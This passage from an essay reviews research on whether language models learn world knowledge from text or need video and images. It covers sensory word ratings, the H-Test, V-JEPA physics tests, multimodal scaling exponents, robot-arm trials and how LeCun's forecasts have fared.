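A 2025 study was less favourable to text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, compared thousands of people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from OpenAI and Google language models. Some ratings were abstract, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through senses such as sight, touch and taste, or through actions with body parts such as the hands, legs and mouth. The models agreed well with people on the abstract features, less well on the sensory ones and least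 well on those about movement.

We would expect that order from LeCun and Browning's argument, since people talk a lot about whether they like things and very little about which muscles they use. But the ratings measure what people think their experience is like, not whether they know how things behave. A model could wrongly rate how much shovelling snow involves the torso and still correctly identify wet snow as heavier than dry snow. Errors about the consequences of movements would be more worrying, but Xu and colleagues did not test for them.

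Another way to test a model's concepts is to ask it which of three things is the odd one out. *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023), a blog post from the month GPT-4 was released, describes GPT-4's choices as often ad hoc. Given an aardvark, a branch and an electrical outlet, GPT-4 picked the aardvark, because the other two are inanimate. It overlooked that aardvarks and branches are both living things. But its answer isn't absurd, and a few dozen such questions are too few to show much.

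Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, and from a Google model that had also learned from images. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, many of which were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. So by 2025 there was good evidence that text-only models sort objects in broadly human ways but do worse on bodily sensations and actions.

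### The look of letters

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) argues that training on text doesn't teach a model even the physical form of text. In its first example, a model correctly described the letter H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, but then wrongly said that it isn't symmetric when folded along the horizontal axis.

The H-Test has ten tasks about how language looks or sounds. In each, the model sees up to 50 examples sorted into groups A and B and has to sort a new one. In one task, the phrases in group A end with a punctuation mark. In others, they contain rhyming words, a repeated word, or a capital letter in an odd place. Six models averaged between 45 and about 60 percent, while random guessing gives 50 percent. Within a family, larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and more examples didn't help.

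Asking the models to reason step by step usually made them perform worse. When one model had to classify "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella", followed by a full stop, it wrote about what the words meant, mentioning tranquil natural settings and protection from the weather, but the correct classification depended on the full stop.

Lee and Lim attribute the failures to a lack of senses, and compare the models to the philosopher Frank Jackson's Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. This explanation is hard to accept for most of the tasks. A one-line program with no senses can check whether the last character is a full stop, because it has access to the characters. A language model receives tokens instead, and the number that stands for a token doesn't show how it is spelled.

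The scores also vary more than the averages suggest. Each task had 200 test items, so guessing would typically score within about 3.5 points of 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude 2 got 77.5 percent on rhymes and 75 percent on words ending in "-ly", which is too high to be luck. A model from Cohere got 20.5 percent on palindromes. Unless it often gave no usable answer, it distinguished palindromes from other words very well but reversed the labels.

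Lee and Lim chose not to ask directly whether, for example, a sentence starts with a vowel, because a model could answer by combining memorised facts: "elephant" starts with E, and E is a vowel. They thus seem to concede that text does contain the information, and that the models failed to connect it to the task. GPT-4 at first scored over 80 percent. The researchers could not reproduce that score a few weeks later, but its successor GPT-4o roughly matched it. Both models' training on images may have helped, as may their size, but tests on open models that also take images didn't explain the improvement.

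### Seeing after reading

If text teaches a model something about the visual world, the model should be able to use it once it gets images. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* by pairing a text-only language model with each of several networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers. They kept both networks in each pair fixed and trained only a linear function to convert the picture network's numbers into inputs for the language model. The language model could then write captions and answer questions about pictures. When paired with a picture network that had never learned from text, it was good at identifying visual properties, such as whether an animal was large, but was more likely to confuse a hippo with an elephant than when paired with the other picture networks.

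A linear function can stretch and rotate a set of points but can't rearrange them in complicated ways, so the result suggests that the two networks, one trained on pictures and the other on words, had organised things similarly.

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) had language models write programs that draw things. They then trained a vision network on the resulting images, without using any photographs. The network could make some sense of real photographs, so the language models must have passed on useful information about how things look.

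The most thorough study of where such abilities come from is *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), by a team that included researchers at Meta. The team ran more than 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 GPU hours. They trained language models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, then connected each to a vision network and trained it further on images with text. Since the image stage was the same, they could trace differences in visual ability to the text the models were first trained on.

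Visual reasoning, the ability to work something out from a picture, came mainly from training on computer code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving with more of this text. It also carried over to different kinds of visual task. Perception, such as recognising what is in the picture, came from a broad mix of text and depended more than visual reasoning did on the vision network and the later training on images. Descriptions of how things look were crucial, but adding more than a small amount soon stopped helping.

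This division is surprising, because LeCun's argument suggests that text about the visible world would be the most useful. Algebra doesn't describe how anything looks, but it presumably helps because counting, comparing and following steps work the same way for images as for equations. If so, the result supports Levine's view that models copy ways of thinking from text at least as much as it supports the view that text contains a picture of the world.

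*Learning to See Before Seeing* also doesn't show that text can replace images, since every model needed some images before it could see anything. A model that can answer questions about photographs also may not understand physics. Models that combine language and vision performed close to chance when Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed them videos of impossible events.

### Predicting well without the map or the law

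The successes so far don't show whether a model has a coherent picture or many partly compatible fragments. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences of moves such as "north" and "east". The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually identify the intersection the taxi had reached.

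If a network has learned a city's map, it should accept the same onward routes for any two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination, however they got there. Networks trained on efficient routes did this only about one time in ten. When the researchers reconstructed a map from a network's predictions, it had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. These errors did little harm on ordinary trips, but Vafa told MIT's news office that closing just 1 percent of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

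Networks trained on random routes had much better maps than those trained on efficient routes, and handled detours better, because efficient routes leave out most of the wrong turns and back streets. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games passed the tests for coherence while one trained on championship games failed, because good players avoid most of the positions that would show how the rules work. These are further examples of reporting bias, but here the researchers could measure its effect and correct it by using different data.

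Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. They trained one on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the forces, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was nonsense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network could predict where a planet would go next, as Kepler could before Newton was born, without having found the law behind it.

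Sutskever's argument assumes that accurate prediction guarantees a world model, and these experiments are good evidence that it doesn't. But they are not evidence that text is a poor source. The orbit network was trained only on positions and the taxi networks only on turns, with no descriptions of gravity or Manhattan. Ordinary text states Newton's law and includes street maps, addresses and complaints about one-way streets. If anything, the orbit experiment is a problem for the hope that a machine will find the laws of physics by predicting what it observes, which is closer to LeCun's programme than to Sutskever's.

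### Text games as small worlds

Text adventure games let researchers test whether language models can predict the consequences of actions, because the game's program records the true state of everything. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the state of a game and an action and asked for the next state. When the action changed something, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9 percent of the time. A simulator that is right 60 percent of the time at each step gets ten steps in a row right less than 1 percent of the time, so nobody could use it to plan very far ahead.

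*Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by changing which text a language model is given. In these games, the player sees only part of the world at a time. After a player has put a key in a drawer and walked into the garden, the text on the screen no longer mentions the key, but a good model should still keep track of the key's location. It can do this by rereading the whole game so far before each prediction, or by writing a summary of the current state and working from that.

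Many systems predict from both the history and a summary of it. Gao and colleagues prove that we can't judge the quality of the summary from how accurately such a system predicts. Suppose the summary is always the same meaningless word. A model that can still read the history can ignore the summary and predict perfectly. If the model can use only the summary and the next action, it can predict perfectly only when histories that call for different predictions have different summaries. The summary must then contain everything about the history that matters for the next step.

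They trained language models in this stricter way on games from TextWorld and ScienceWorld. TextWorld provided 2,726 recorded playthroughs with about 121,000 steps, in worlds of up to 12 rooms. The models predicted the next step about as well as before, but their summaries matched the true state of the game up to 57 percent better. The advantage grew when the models had to predict further ahead without seeing what happened, from 5 percent after one step to 80 percent after nine.

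So a language model that predicts the next observation well may still track the world poorly, and different training can improve this without any pictures. This supports the optimists about text, because the training method was partly at fault. However, Gao and colleagues gave the models a list of the kinds of fact to record, taken from the games' own programs, so the models didn't have to discover which aspects of the world matter. The games are also much simpler than a real kitchen. In the games, a drawer is either open or closed, and how hard it is pulled doesn't matter.

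## What models learn from video, and what video adds to text

A video of someone opening a drawer shows how fast the drawer slides and how the cutlery shifts inside, details that text games leave out. If LeCun is right, a model trained on enough video should learn such details on its own, and a model trained on text should benefit from training on video too. Since 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere have tested both predictions.

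### Surprise at impossible events

Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists show them two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and time how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) gave the same kind of test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In one pair of videos, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in the first but never reappears in the second. V-JEPA receives the first frames of each video and predicts its own description of the next ones. The distance between the predicted and actual descriptions counts as surprise. The model gets a pair right if this distance is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50 percent.

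With no training for the task, V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab, three collections of such videos. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned mainly from text, also did barely better than untrained networks.

These results support LeCun's claim about method better than his claim about data, because VideoMAEv2 had also learned from video. The comparison with the language-based models is also inexact, because they had to say in words which of two videos was impossible. A model could fail because it processed or compared the videos poorly, even if it had learned that balls don't vanish. Garrido and colleagues caution that the scores don't show that such models are incapable of learning physics.

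V-JEPA learned some physical principles better than others. A smaller version did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, and scored 98 percent on tests of whether an object needs something to rest on. It did no better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to understand them.

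The amount of video mattered surprisingly little. A model trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials, which it went through about 2,000 times, still scored above 70 percent on every property considered in this experiment. Those 128 hours are less than 1 percent of the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. A model trained on short clips of people moving and throwing things scored close to chance, although that collection runs to 168 hours by Assran and colleagues' count. These results are good evidence that video can teach a machine that hidden objects still exist. They also count against the bandwidth argument, because the content of the videos mattered more than their size in bytes.

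### Harder tests

Several of the same researchers then built a more difficult test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to make 1,416 realistic videos in which objects disappear from view, sometimes because the camera turns away. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should bounce off a brick if there is one in the way, and roll straight on if there isn't. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by rating certain movements as unlikely regardless of the setting.

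| Model | What it learned to predict | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned description | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned description | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | Compressed video code | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 |

Each model's score on the new test is its best after trying different settings, and the scores are still close to what guessing would get. On another 344 videos, whose answers Meta kept secret, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4 percent and Gemini 56.1 percent, so the advantage of having learned from video had disappeared. People scored 92.4 percent.

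Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, doesn't use LeCun's architecture, but it scored 85 percent on the older test, far above the pixel predictor. Like V-JEPA, it predicts something more compact than pixels. On the new test it did no better than chance. This fits earlier research that Garrido and colleagues cite, which found that video generators model physics incompletely. A generator can make a convincing film of a rolling ball even if its prediction error doesn't rise when a ball rolls through a brick. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

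Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether more video, or video closer to what a child sees, would help. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, compared with 54 percent for the model trained on 128 hours of tutorials and 52 percent for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on 1.73 million hours. (V-JEPA 2's score in the table is higher because it is from the best of many settings.) Su and colleagues suspect that a learner needs a record of its own actions and movements as well as visual data.

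These scores are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. When every model scores near chance, a test can't show whether more video helps. V-JEPA 2 might have learned plenty of physics and still fail because it loses track of objects soon after they go out of sight. The original V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, and Bordes and colleagues designed their videos to demand a lot of short-term memory. The scores do show that a million hours of video did not give these models the grasp of objects that babies show in their first year.

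The development of V-JEPA 2 provides better evidence about quantity. When Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by one point. Choosing better scenes from the YouTube part of the collection raised accuracy by 1.4 points over using that part unfiltered. LeCun's argument relies on the large supply of video, but the extra video helped the model a little on these tasks, and selection helped at least as much.

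V-JEPA 2 did better than language-based systems at anticipating what people will do. In a test with cooking videos, a model sees a clip that stops one second before the next action, such as washing the sink, and makes five guesses about what that action will be. With a small network trained to turn its descriptions into guesses, V-JEPA 2 included the right action 39.7 percent of the time, averaged over the types of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6 percent. A version of V-JEPA 2 with only 300 million parameters scored 32.7 percent. Watching video seems to teach a model something useful about the next second or so, but accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

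### Training on text and video together

Most models that handle both language and images are built from already trained language models, which makes it hard to tell where their abilities came from. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, trained models on text and visual data together from the start. The models predict text one token at a time and learn to produce the next video frame by removing noise from a compressed representation of it.

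Two details of the design limit what the results can show about LeCun's view. The compressed descriptions come from SigLIP 2, a vision network trained on captioned pictures, so language had already influenced the visual half of the training. The models also received only one frame per second. A glass falls from a kitchen counter in less than half a second, so the frames would typically show it on the counter and then broken on the floor, but not falling.

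A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of video predicted ordinary web pages slightly better than a model trained on the same amount of text alone, but did slightly worse on a more unusual collection of notes. Adding captioned pictures instead of video made text prediction worse, apparently because captions are unlike other writing.

Tong and colleagues conclude that video and language don't compete, and that developers can add large amounts of video without harming a model's language. The result is also a problem for the view that text leaves out most of what matters. If video supplied a lot of missing knowledge that helped to predict what people write, doubling the data with video should have noticeably improved text prediction. LeCun could reply that people seldom write about what video teaches, so the knowledge barely affects a prediction score averaged over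 web pages. That is plausible, but it would make text prediction a poor way to find out what video adds.

Text helped the models with vision more than visual data helped them with text. With the amount of visual data fixed, every increase in text made the models better at generating pictures that match a description. This is partly expected, because a model has to understand a phrase like "a red cube on a blue sphere" before it can draw the scene.

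The result that most favours LeCun comes from navigation models that predict what a robot's camera will see next, given four frames from the camera and an action written as numbers in ordinary text. A program can then plan a route much as V-JEPA 2's planner does, by comparing predicted views with a photograph of the destination. This is the kind of world model LeCun wants. Models trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of other data planned better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Video without text helped most, though captioned pictures and even text helped too. In another experiment, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1 percent of the training data.

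So a machine can learn most of what it needs for this task by watching and then getting a little experience of acting, as LeCun recommends in his cake analogy. One of the models also followed typed instructions, such as "get out of the shadow!", that were unlike the examples of actions it was trained on. That ability presumably depended on the text as well as the video.

### Pictures or blanks

Adding pictures to a training set usually adds captions too, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the model. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order, including the text around the pictures. The only difference was that one model received the pictures and the other received blank filler of the same length. The researchers did this at six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the ones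 a model uses for any given token), with up to 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with accompanying text. They used still pictures, not video.

On ordinary text, the pictures made almost no difference. The penalty for wrong predictions differed between the paired models by 0.006 percent on average, and never by more than about 0.13 percent. On text that came with pictures, the model with blanks had a penalty 3.4 percent higher at the smallest computing budget and 8.1 percent higher at the largest. A gap is expected there, because a caption is easier to guess after seeing the photograph. Its growth is more interesting, because it means that larger training runs made better use of the pictures.

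The researchers also gave the models spatial problems entirely in words, such as working out where someone ends up after a series of turns. If pictures teach spatial knowledge that text lacks, models trained on pictures should do better on these problems. At the largest model size, they scored 44.3 percent, compared with 39.9 percent for models trained without pictures. The average gains during training were about 3 points for locating objects, 3 for navigation and 5 for planning how to stack blocks.

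This is the cleanest evidence so far that training on pictures teaches a model something it can use when given only text, and it supports LeCun's view. But the gain is small compared with the improvement from size alone in the models given blanks instead of pictures. Their average score rose from 15.1 percent at 71 million parameters to 39.9 percent at 3 billion. The advantage from pictures also varied across model sizes, and was only about 1.2 points at the two sizes below the largest.

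The pattern of gains doesn't fit the thinness argument very well either. Pictures helped models track and update an arrangement. On physical common sense, which LeCun says is missing from text, they gave little average advantage during training. In the block-stacking problems, the largest model trained with pictures solved 27.6 percent, against 21.0 percent for its twin. Yet more of its failures came from breaking the rules, 882 against 427, often by trying to pick up a block with another block on top. The twin's plans were more often legal but incomplete, so it may have had fewer opportunities to go wrong. Photographs of towers show what a finished tower looks like, but not that the top block has to come off first. Video would show that, so repeating this experiment with video would be a much better test of LeCun's view.

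Three months earlier, in July, the same group had estimated that a model trained on text plus 30 percent as many tokens of pictures with text needs about 17 percent more computing in total to match a text-only model at predicting text (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*). If the additional tokens hadn't helped the model predict text, it would have needed 30 percent more. This benefit probably came from the words around the pictures, because blanks did just as well as pictures on ordinary text.

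Sutskever's "exchange rate" between text and vision has a rough counterpart in these experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) estimated how much training on text alone helps a model that later learns from pictures paired with text. For predicting captions, it took about 77 tokens of earlier text to replace one token of captioned pictures, a rate of 0.013. For documents that mix pictures with ordinary paragraphs, one token of earlier text did as much as 1.34 tokens of the mixed data. The rates differ by a factor of 100, yet both kinds of data contain pictures. They differ mainly in the writing, since web captions are short and oddly phrased. The low rate for captions therefore probably reflects their style more than how little text can teach a machine about the visible world.

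Liew and colleagues also compared mixing in pictures from the start with adding them after a long period of text. With the same total data, mixing early protected the model's text ability, while adding pictures late gave better predictions on captions. The advantage on captions shrank as models grew. Neither schedule follows the order LeCun recommends, which is to start with vision and add language later.

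### What "data-hungry" means

Tong and colleagues report that vision is "significantly more data-hungry than language". The statement has a precise meaning. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computing $C$, a developer can have a larger network or more data but not both. By training many combinations, researchers find the best split for each budget, and then describe how it changes as the budget grows:

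$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The exponent $b$ was 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. With 100 times as much compute, the best amount of text is therefore about 11 times as large, and the best amount of visual data about 18 times as large.

The difference matters because one model has to learn from both text and visual data. Combining the two formulas gives $D_{\text{best}} \propto N^{b/a}$. When a network grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, its best amount of text rises by a factor of 180 and its best amount of visual data by a factor of about 2,500, so it needs 14 times as much visual data relative to text. For growth from 1 billion to a trillion parameters, that factor is 51. A developer would have to give the model too little visual data or far more text than is efficient.

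These factors are extrapolations from much smaller models, and they depend on the type of network. Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. The exponents for that design were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, so by the same calculation, the relative need for visual data would grow about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at a trillion.

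Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) got different exponents. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models for *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* and found no difference between text and vision.

| Study | Data | Exponent for parameters ($a$) | Exponent for data ($b$) | Growth in data with 100 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, standard networks | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 11 times |
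| | Pictures | 0.37 | 0.63 | 18 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 15 times |
| | Pictures | 0.36 | 0.64 | 19 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times |
| | Pictures with captions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Wu and colleagues, July 2026 | Text | 0.65 | 0.35 | 5 times |
| | Text with pictures | 0.62 | 0.38 | 6 times |

The results for text differ more between studies than the results for text and vision differ within any one study. The studies also define vision differently. Tong's team measured how well a model removes noise from descriptions of photographs. Khandelwal's team measured how well a model predicts picture codes and captions, while Wu's measured only how well it predicts the accompanying words. An exponent therefore depends on the whole training method, not just on the pictures. None of these measurements used moving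 images, so they don't show how much video a machine would need to learn how things fall.

Even if vision does need more data than language, the two camps can interpret the result in opposite ways. Those who want models to learn from video first can argue that vision models keep improving with more data well past the point where a developer would rather make a language model larger, and that video is the only source with data to spare. Those who think text is the richer source can argue that vision needs more data because a model learns less from each visual token.

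The exponent can't decide between these readings. A common formula for the prediction loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the part that no amount of training removes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how fast the rest falls with a larger network and with more data. The best split then has $b = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. A value of 0.63 means that $\beta$ is about 0.59 times $\alpha$, so more data reduces the loss more slowly than a larger network does. It doesn't say whether more pictures help a model more or less than more text would. Khandelwal's team estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. In their experiments, doubling the visual data removed about 30 percent of the loss due to limited data, and doubling the text removed about 21 percent. That is mildly encouraging for the video-first view.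 But a lower loss on pictures could come from learning about wallpaper as easily as from learning about gravity, which is the problem that epiplexity has too.

Khandelwal and colleagues also found that visual data quickly loses value when repeated. A second pass was worth 63 percent as much as new data, a third 23 percent and a fifth 3 percent. This supports LeCun's argument from supply, since a model that gains little from repetition needs new data, and there is plenty of new video. But the V-JEPA model that learned about hidden objects from 128 hours of video, repeated about 2,000 times, is evidence against the need for new data.

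Adding 100 billion visual tokens to a trillion tokens of text cancelled the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens for Khandelwal's models, whereas adding video did almost no harm to Tong's. Text helped Khandelwal's models understand pictures but made them worse at generating them, while Tong's team found that text improved generation. Khandelwal's models predict pictures as sequences of codes and Tong's remove noise from descriptions, so the way a network represents pictures may determine whether text and vision help or hinder each other. It is too early to make strong general claims, in either direction, about what vision adds to language.

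### Robots built on language and robots built on video

A robot that clears a table would be stronger evidence than any of these measurements, and engineers are trying to build one from both kinds of model. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main designs. Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's system, start from a model of text and images and learn to output movements directly, usually without predicting their results. Other systems start from video. UniPi generates a short video of the task, and a second network infers the movements that would produce it. V-JEPA 2 and the Dreamer models predict abstract representations instead of images.

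Zhang and colleagues think that relying only on language-based models limits a robot's ability to predict and plan far ahead, and they report that researchers have begun combining these models with explicit world models. This is a judgement about designs, not a comparison of the robots' performance.

Assran and colleagues made such a comparison, using robot arms in two laboratories that none of the systems had seen in training. In both laboratories, they tested V-JEPA 2 against Octo, which learned to imitate recorded robot movements. In the second, they also tested it against Cosmos. Each system attempted each task ten times in each laboratory where it was tested.

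| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 beat Octo easily, although Octo had learned from more than a million recorded movements and V-JEPA 2's action predictor from 23,000. The result is good evidence for planning with a world model learned largely from video, but it doesn't show that video is better than language. Octo is a vision-language-action model, but in this test it received photographs of the goal, as V-JEPA 2 did, so skill with language could hardly have helped it. The two systems also chose their movements differently, Octo by imitation and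 V-JEPA 2 by predicting the results of many possible actions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a robot built on a strong language model would have done.

The comparison with Cosmos is more informative about LeCun's claims. Cosmos had learned from far more video than V-JEPA 2, but it failed every attempt to move a cup or a box to a new place. It also needed four minutes to choose each action, so one attempt takes more than an hour. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many possibilities at each step. This supports his view that a robot should predict descriptions rather than pictures, and it is further evidence that the amount of video matters less than how a model uses it. The test wasn't neutral, though, because V-JEPA 2's developers adapted Cosmos themselves. They believe this was the first attempt to control a robot with it.

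Even V-JEPA 2 was far from being able to clear a table. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move. Its predictions also became less accurate with each step, and the number of possible plans grew exponentially, so it needed photographs of the intermediate stages.

A fair test of whether language or video gives a robot a better start would compare two networks of the same size, one trained on text and images and the other on video, with the same robot data and the same way of choosing actions. Neither of these comparisons did that. The best robots may need both language and video. By LeCun's own account, a language model can list the steps of a journey but can't supply the muscle movements, while V-JEPA 2 can find the movements if someone gives it the steps. Assran and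 colleagues suggest connecting their world model to a language model so that people could tell the robot what to do instead of showing it a photograph of the finished job.

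## How the predictions fared and why the argument persists

If text carries too little information to teach a machine how the world works, systems built mainly on text should eventually hit a limit. LeCun has said where he expects that limit to be and, in a few cases, by when.

| Forecast | Made | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems trained on language alone will stay shallow | 2022 | No date | Wrong about mathematics and code if today's models count, otherwise untested |
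| Nobody sensible will use autoregressive language models | 2023 | 2028 | Not yet due, and no sign of it |
| A new kind of system will replace language models at the centre of AI | 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Machines will learn mostly by watching | 2016 | No date | Has not happened |
| Public text will run short | 2024 | No date | Partly right, but progress continued |
| Robots and driverless cars will lag behind language | 2023 | No date | Right |
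| No human-level AI within two years | 2025 | January 2027 | Right so far, if "human-level" includes physical skill |

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

In 2022 Browning and LeCun wrote that language models were "doomed to a shallow understanding" and that a coherent view of the world was "far beyond their ken". By December 2026, systems built around language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so "shallow" no longer fairly describes what these systems can do in mathematics. They also wrote most of the new code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of those companies' research, though they were still much better at problems with checkable answers than at open-ended ones.

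LeCun has given some ground here. In January 2024 he told TIME that language models "can't really reason". A year later he took part in a discussion at Davos, which the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* transcribes. There he listed four things that language models could not do: understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason, and make complex plans. By October 2026, when he spoke in Seoul, he was granting that they excel at programming and mathematics, and he put the gap in the physical world. (The account is in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald story, whose title means "'AI godfather' Yann LeCun: the next generation of AI must understand the real world".)

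LeCun's boldest forecast is about autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time and add each new token to the input for the next. He made it at the NYU debate in March 2023 and repeated it that May at Northeastern University. A listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), record it as "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them". At Davos in January 2025 he gave them "probably three to five years" more, which moved the latest date from 2028 to 2030. He also softened the claim to say that people would stop using them as the central component of an AI system. Neither deadline has passed, but most leading systems still rely on language models.

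According to the notes, LeCun's reason was that an autoregressive model drifts away from the correct answer exponentially. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of being a mistake that ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is then

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The formula is right if mistakes are independent and can't be undone. But a model can notice an error and go back, as people do when they write a proof. AI systems have written long correct proofs, which shows that the assumption fails in practice.

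This reasoning also doesn't depend on how much information text contains. A model trained to predict a million hours of video token by token would have the same fault. If developers switch by 2028 to language models that draft a whole page at once and then refine it, LeCun's forecast will have come true without supporting the bandwidth argument.

The forecast that machines would learn mostly by watching has done worse. According to the Northeastern notes, LeCun said that general intelligence would probably emerge from learning how the world works by observation, "the way babies and animals do it". He set no date, and at Davos he said that the new methods might take a few years to work. He was right that most learning would be self-supervised, but so far the most capable systems have learned mainly from text, with images as an addition.

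He has been right about robots. In his Harvard slides of March 2024, he wrote that "we are nowhere near human-level AI today", again citing the teenage driver and the dinner table. In Seoul he pointed out that there was still no robot that could do a task without training for it, and no Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but only within limited areas. Martin Hebert, a roboticist and dean at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He says that picking up a coffee mug is much more complex than predicting the next word, because it involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup.

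The lag in robotics shows that physical skill is hard for machines, but it is less clear how much this successful prediction supports the argument about text. A shortage of information in text would explain the lag, but so would clumsy hands or a shortage of recordings of robots acting. Even V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video, needed photographs of the intermediate stages to move a cup.

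### Whether text has run out

In January 2024, LeCun described 10 trillion tokens as more or less all the public text, and a year later he described 20 or 30 trillion as "almost all" of it. The public internet did not triple in a year, so either the first estimate was too low or he was counting different things.

Still, the supply of human writing is limited, and the idea that AI is using it up has become familiar. It appears in the title of a contributed essay 钛媒体 published in July 2026, *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来* ("After AI runs out of books to read, two AI godfathers bet on opposite futures").

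Running out of public text would stop progress only if developers had nothing else to train on, and LeCun himself thinks they have other data. In Paris in July 2026 he promoted a plan called Tapestry, which The Next Web describes. Countries, universities and companies would each train a model on their own data and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them into a shared model. LeCun argues that this model could beat those of the big companies because so much valuable data is private. If he is right, the public internet is a poor measure of how much text is available for training.

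### What developers added to text

Developers have supplemented ordinary text with images, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and tools, and each side can plausibly cite these additions as evidence for its view.

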